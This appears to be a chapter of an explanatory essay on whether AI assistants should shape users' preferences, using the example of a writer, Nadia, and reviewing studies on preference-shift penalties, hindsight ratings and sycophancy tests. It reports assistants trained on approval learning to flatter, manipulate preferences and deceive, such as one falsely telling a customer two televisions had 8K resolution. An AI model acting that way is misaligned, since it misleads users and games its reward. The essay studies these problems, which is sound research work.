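| December Nadia | 3 | 9 | 5 |

If we give January Nadia weight $w$ and December Nadia weight $1 - w$, criticism scores $3 + 4w$ and reassurance scores $9 - 5w$. Criticism scores higher only if $w$ is above two thirds. The formula makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose $w$ and assume that a point means the same to Nadia in both months. The formula also leaves out whether the influence on her was open.

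### The case against paternalism

Nadia is an adult who knows that criticism could improve her stories and has decided she would rather enjoy writing them. A friend who kept pointing out plot holes after she asked him to stop would be overstepping, and a company that did the same to millions of people, based on a theory about what they really wanted, would be overstepping on a much larger scale.

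The developer would also be acting on very little knowledge of Nadia's life. It has her transcripts, which may not mention that her mother is ill or that an hour of praise is the best part of her week. If Nadia misjudges what is good for her, she can notice and correct a mistake that affects only her, whereas a developer's misjudgment would affect every user at once.

The developer also can't justify itself by pointing to where her preference came from. People acquire most of their tastes from others, as Hayek said of his own taste for Jane Austen. If a company could discount preferences because their origin was suspicious, it would mostly investigate the ones it already disliked. It has no neutral alternative to offer, because a year of criticism would have shaped her too. And people don't usually think they are bound by what they wanted at the start of the year.

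OpenAI's published rules for its models give this view some weight. The *Model Spec* (2025) includes defaults that users can override, and OpenAI has written elsewhere that its models "should empower users to make their own best decisions". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for user freedom among the things the document is meant to define. But in August 2025, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that if a user asked whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think it through and not give an answer. A user who wanted a plain opinion could fairly call that paternalistic.

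All this is a strong argument against refusing Nadia the praise she asks for, but a much weaker one against a developer that stops rewarding its assistant for making her want praise, since she can still ask for it and get it. Respect for people's choices also doesn't always settle what to do, because a person's choices can conflict. In another version of Alice's story, she tells the assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later orders fast food and asks it to disregard her earlier instruction.

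### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues formalize this disagreement using their model of people whose preferences an assistant can change. They compare eight notions of alignment, each of which uses a different set of judgements to score the assistant.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self, at the time | Rewards making people easier to please |
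| Final reward | The last self, looking back on everything | Rewards this even more freely |
| Initial reward | The first self, throughout | Locks in old preferences |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Misses later harm and limits what the assistant can do |
| Natural-shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the assistant | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward bad influence |
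| Constrained real-time reward | Each self, but only if the assistant leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the assistant may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often allows nothing but inaction |

The first four notions use versions of the person that actually exist at some point. If one session of reassurance turns January Nadia into December Nadia, real-time and final reward both favour reassurance once enough sessions are counted, much as real-time reward favoured quick answers for the man who got used to them. Initial reward favours criticism throughout. Myopic reward favours criticism in January, but if something other than reassurance turns her into December Nadia, it favours reassurance from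 then on.

Natural-shifts reward scores responses by what Nadia would have wanted without the assistant. If there was an 80% chance that she would still have been like January Nadia, criticism scores $0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 3 = 6.2$ and reassurance scores 5. The result depends on a guess about what she would have been like without the assistant. The constrained version forbids the assistant to change the chances of her preferences shifting at all. It would rule out reassurance that made her like praise more, and also criticism so useful that she kept valuing it more than she otherwise would have. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, only doing nothing satisfies this constraint.

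Privileged reward uses a chosen standard, such as what Nadia would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, which avoids having to guess how her preferences would have developed naturally. It works only as well as the standard chosen, and even a good standard can lead the assistant to change her, as with the would-be poet who came to hate writing.

The last notion, ParetoUD, is the authors' own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every self the person could become prefers the assistant's policy $\pi$ to inaction, or is at least indifferent:

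$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is one of those selves, $EU_\theta$ is the total reward that self would expect to give, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The "Pareto" part then rules out any policy if another acceptable policy is better for one self and no worse for the others. Criticism fails for Nadia because December Nadia values it at 3 and having no assistant at 5. Reassurance fails because January Nadia values it at 4. Unless there is a third option, the assistant should do nothing. An answer that named two problems and praised what worked would pass if both selves valued it at 6.

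That result is attractive when such an answer exists, but Carroll and colleagues concede that it often doesn't, and that in some settings only inaction passes. They suggest that developers in those settings should ask whether to build the system at all. They conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples show that these notions can fail, but don't prove that every possible notion must. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

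Three of the four tests have rough counterparts among the formulas. Initial reward uses the person's earlier preferences, final reward uses their later ones, and privileged reward could represent an independent standard. None of the formulas measures whether the influence was open. This matters because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a different story can make the influence in their conspiracy-theory example seem desirable while every number stays the same. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads opera but comes to like it after someone takes him to one.

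### Limits on how an assistant may change someone

A person may also have preferences about how her preferences may change, called meta-preferences. Nadia might accept coming to like praise through experience but not through deception. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't represent meta-preferences directly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make them central. They treat alignment as a problem of control, in which an assistant pursues a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it changes her.

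They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They also separate what the AI does from how its designers present it, so that a default setting or a row of buttons counts as influence too. They then propose five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** The assistant shouldn't set the layers against each other, for instance by feeding Nadia's wish for praise while she still thinks of herself as a serious writer.
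- **Reflective endorsement.** She shouldn't look back on the whole course of events with regret.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors behind her preferences shouldn't grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When the assistant has little idea what she really wants, it should keep her options open.

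The limits can make up for one another's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement has the same flaw as asking the later Nadia, because a thoroughly changed person may regret nothing. But if the assistant changed her by persuading her that her stories were better than they are, it has violated the epistemic integrity limit. A researcher could test for this by asking her how likely an editor is to accept each story, then scoring her forecasts. If the editor declines a story, her squared error is 0.36 if she said 60% and 0.01 if she said 10%. Kanwal and Tran suggest scores of this kind for beliefs about the future.

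Bounded influence is harder to apply. Kanwal and Tran define the gap $\Delta_t$ as the distance between the person's expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline at time $t$, then require

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}.$$

Suppose Nadia becomes 10 points more likely to choose reassurance and stays that way. The gap uses 10 points of the budget each week, so a budget of 200 runs out after 20 weeks, even though she stopped changing in the first week. A lasting improvement of the same size would use up the budget just as fast. Kanwal and Tran introduce the second condition to limit the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap, so it would allow a jump to just under the cap in one afternoon.

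The paper acknowledges that it doesn't specify how to separate the layers, how to measure conflict or distance, how large the tolerances should be, what baseline to use or how to estimate factual error. It suggests that a human tutor might be the right baseline for a teaching system, and concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing course involves addiction or discrimination. It reports no experiments, and its five limits are proposals, not survey findings. Nobody asked users which changes in themselves they would accept, though that would be a fairly easy place to start.

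### Penalising shifts beyond natural drift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had already tried a version of bounded influence on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of what a recommender had shown people and what those people chose, to predict how an unreleased recommender would change preferences. For comparison, they estimated how preferences would change if recommendations were random, and called this the natural shift.

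They then trained a recommender to suit three versions of each user, giving each equal weight: the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would have become with random recommendations. This gives the recommender less to gain by changing her preferences, because only the current version of her would have the changed ones.

| Score for the items users chose | Trained for engagement alone | Trained with the added terms |
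|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The improvement in the lower two rows is unsurprising, because the training targeted those scores. The loss of engagement is more informative. It is about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. A company might find the comparison with a short-sighted recommender easier to accept. The penalised version's engagement score was only about 8% below the 5.71 that the short-sighted recommender reached without any penalty.

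These figures come from training on the simulated users themselves. A real developer would have to rely on the learned model, and when the team did so, the penalised recommender still performed much better. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The ranking was right, but a developer who used the estimate to decide whether a product was safe enough could have made a serious mistake.

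The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and assumed that they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices. Applying the method to an assistant would be harder. Random recommendations are a tolerable stand-in for having no recommender, but random answers from an assistant would be useless, so a developer would probably have to compare users with people who have an assistant trained without user feedback. The penalty would also discourage good changes, such as a tutor getting a student to enjoy algebra, because it applies to good and bad influence alike.

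### Ratings after the outcome is known

Some flattery gets high ratings only because users rate it before they learn how it harmed them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters a plausible outcome first. After the assistant gives advice, a language model simulates what the user decides and what happens next, and the rater then judges the advice. The simulation can predict the outcome without using what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

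The team trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. Only the assistant could see each product's features. As training on immediate ratings went on, simulated customers became more satisfied, but their purchases suited them less. For example, the assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it when neither did.

The ratings used in training came from another language model, but 200 people then tried the resulting assistants. They rated their satisfaction, learned whether their purchase met their requirements, and then rated their satisfaction again.

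| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the choice served them (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally. A developer comparing thumbs-up ratings would have seen almost no difference between an assistant that led most people to regret their decision and one that didn't.

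Shopping suits this method because the outcome of a purchase is easy to simulate: a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. It is much harder to simulate what happens to a short story, or to a marriage after a week of one-sided advice, and Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage situations will need a more elaborate method. Simulating outcomes also adds computation to each rating. On a general test of sycophancy, the shopping assistant improved only slightly, with a rate of 66.7% compared with 68.5% for the original model. Training on immediate ratings raised the rate to 70%.

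The method treats what the user wants as fixed, so it corrects for mistaken expectations but not for changed preferences. If Nadia learns that an editor rejected her story and still gives the assistant's praise five out of five, the hindsight rating rewards praise. If someone's preferences have already shifted, a later rating may even be worse than an early one, because it reflects preferences the assistant has helped to shape.

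### Thumbs, return visits and tests before release

A simpler remedy is to give users' approval less weight. Meta's experiment with heart reactions suggests that the weight matters, since a small weight changed the assistant much less than a large one. The drawback is that developers lose information paid raters can't supply, including complaints from users whose problems the assistant failed to solve.

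In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback after the GPT-4o episode and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it did not say how much weight it gave each. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, but published no evidence that they worked.

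But in the same statement, OpenAI said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful to them. That inference is reasonable for someone who returns to have her accounts checked, but less safe for someone like Nadia, who returns for praise. OpenAI also argued that its goals match its users', since people who get real help will keep subscribing. That is true only to the extent that users can tell real help from answers that merely feel helpful.

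Testing for sycophancy before release, as OpenAI promised to do after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, doesn't depend on users' approval. A good test has to include cases in which the user is right. Otherwise, an assistant that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. If the user is right in 50 of 100 questions, that assistant fails those 50. The test should also include the memory profiles that made some models much more agreeable, and users who seem easily led, since a model may treat such users differently.

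Such tests cost less than a trial on people, and they can catch a bad version before it reaches anyone. But they measure the assistant rather than its users, so an assistant could pass all of them and still leave its users less patient with criticism, just by being pleasant and always available.

### Letting people choose criticism

Developers could also let users choose a style that challenges them. This would address much of the worry about paternalism, and the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that many people would choose a less agreeable assistant. Users can already get part of this by asking for a sterner style, where the model's manner is a default they can override.

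It may help to give users an easy way to signal that they don't want more of what they have just spent time on. In Shirali's model, they can do this by pressing a button that takes a little effort and brings no benefit of its own. They no longer have to refuse whole sessions to send that signal, and they need substantially less foresight. This result is theoretical and requires an algorithm that responds to the button. A developer could test it by adding a button marked "I liked this, but it didn't help" and checking whether answers improved for the people who pressed it.

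Letting users choose the assistant's style helps least the people whose preferences have changed most. In January Nadia would pick the critical style, but by December she would switch it off. A developer could let her set a notice period in January, say a week, for any later switch. In December she could still get reassurance, but only if she wanted it all week. Her earlier choice would then delay the switch without preventing it, though the week may feel very long if she wants some kindness because her mother has just died.
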